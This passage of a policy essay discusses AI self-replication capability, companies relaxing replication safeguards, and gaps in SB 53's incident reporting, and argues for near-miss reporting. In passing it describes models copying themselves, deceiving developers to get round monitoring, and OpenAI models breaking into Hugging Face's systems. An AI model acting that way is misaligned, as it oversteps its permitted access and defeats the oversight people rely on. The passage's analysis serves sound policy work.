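A warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and the record on self-replication is not encouraging. According to Air and colleagues, success on the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI stopped treating replication as a capability that could hold up a release, and Anthropic downgraded it from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a checkpoint. In 2026, Anthropic dropped it from its capability thresholds. The companies may have had good reasons, since an AI that can copy itself may still be unable to do much harm, but they didn't tighten these rules as the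 ability grew.

The law could also miss many failures. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A case where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the law may not have required a report. Requiring developers to report near misses would help people recognise more failures. In the table, if each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, recognising every failure instead of one in ten cuts the chance of a success without warning from 53 percent to 10 percent.
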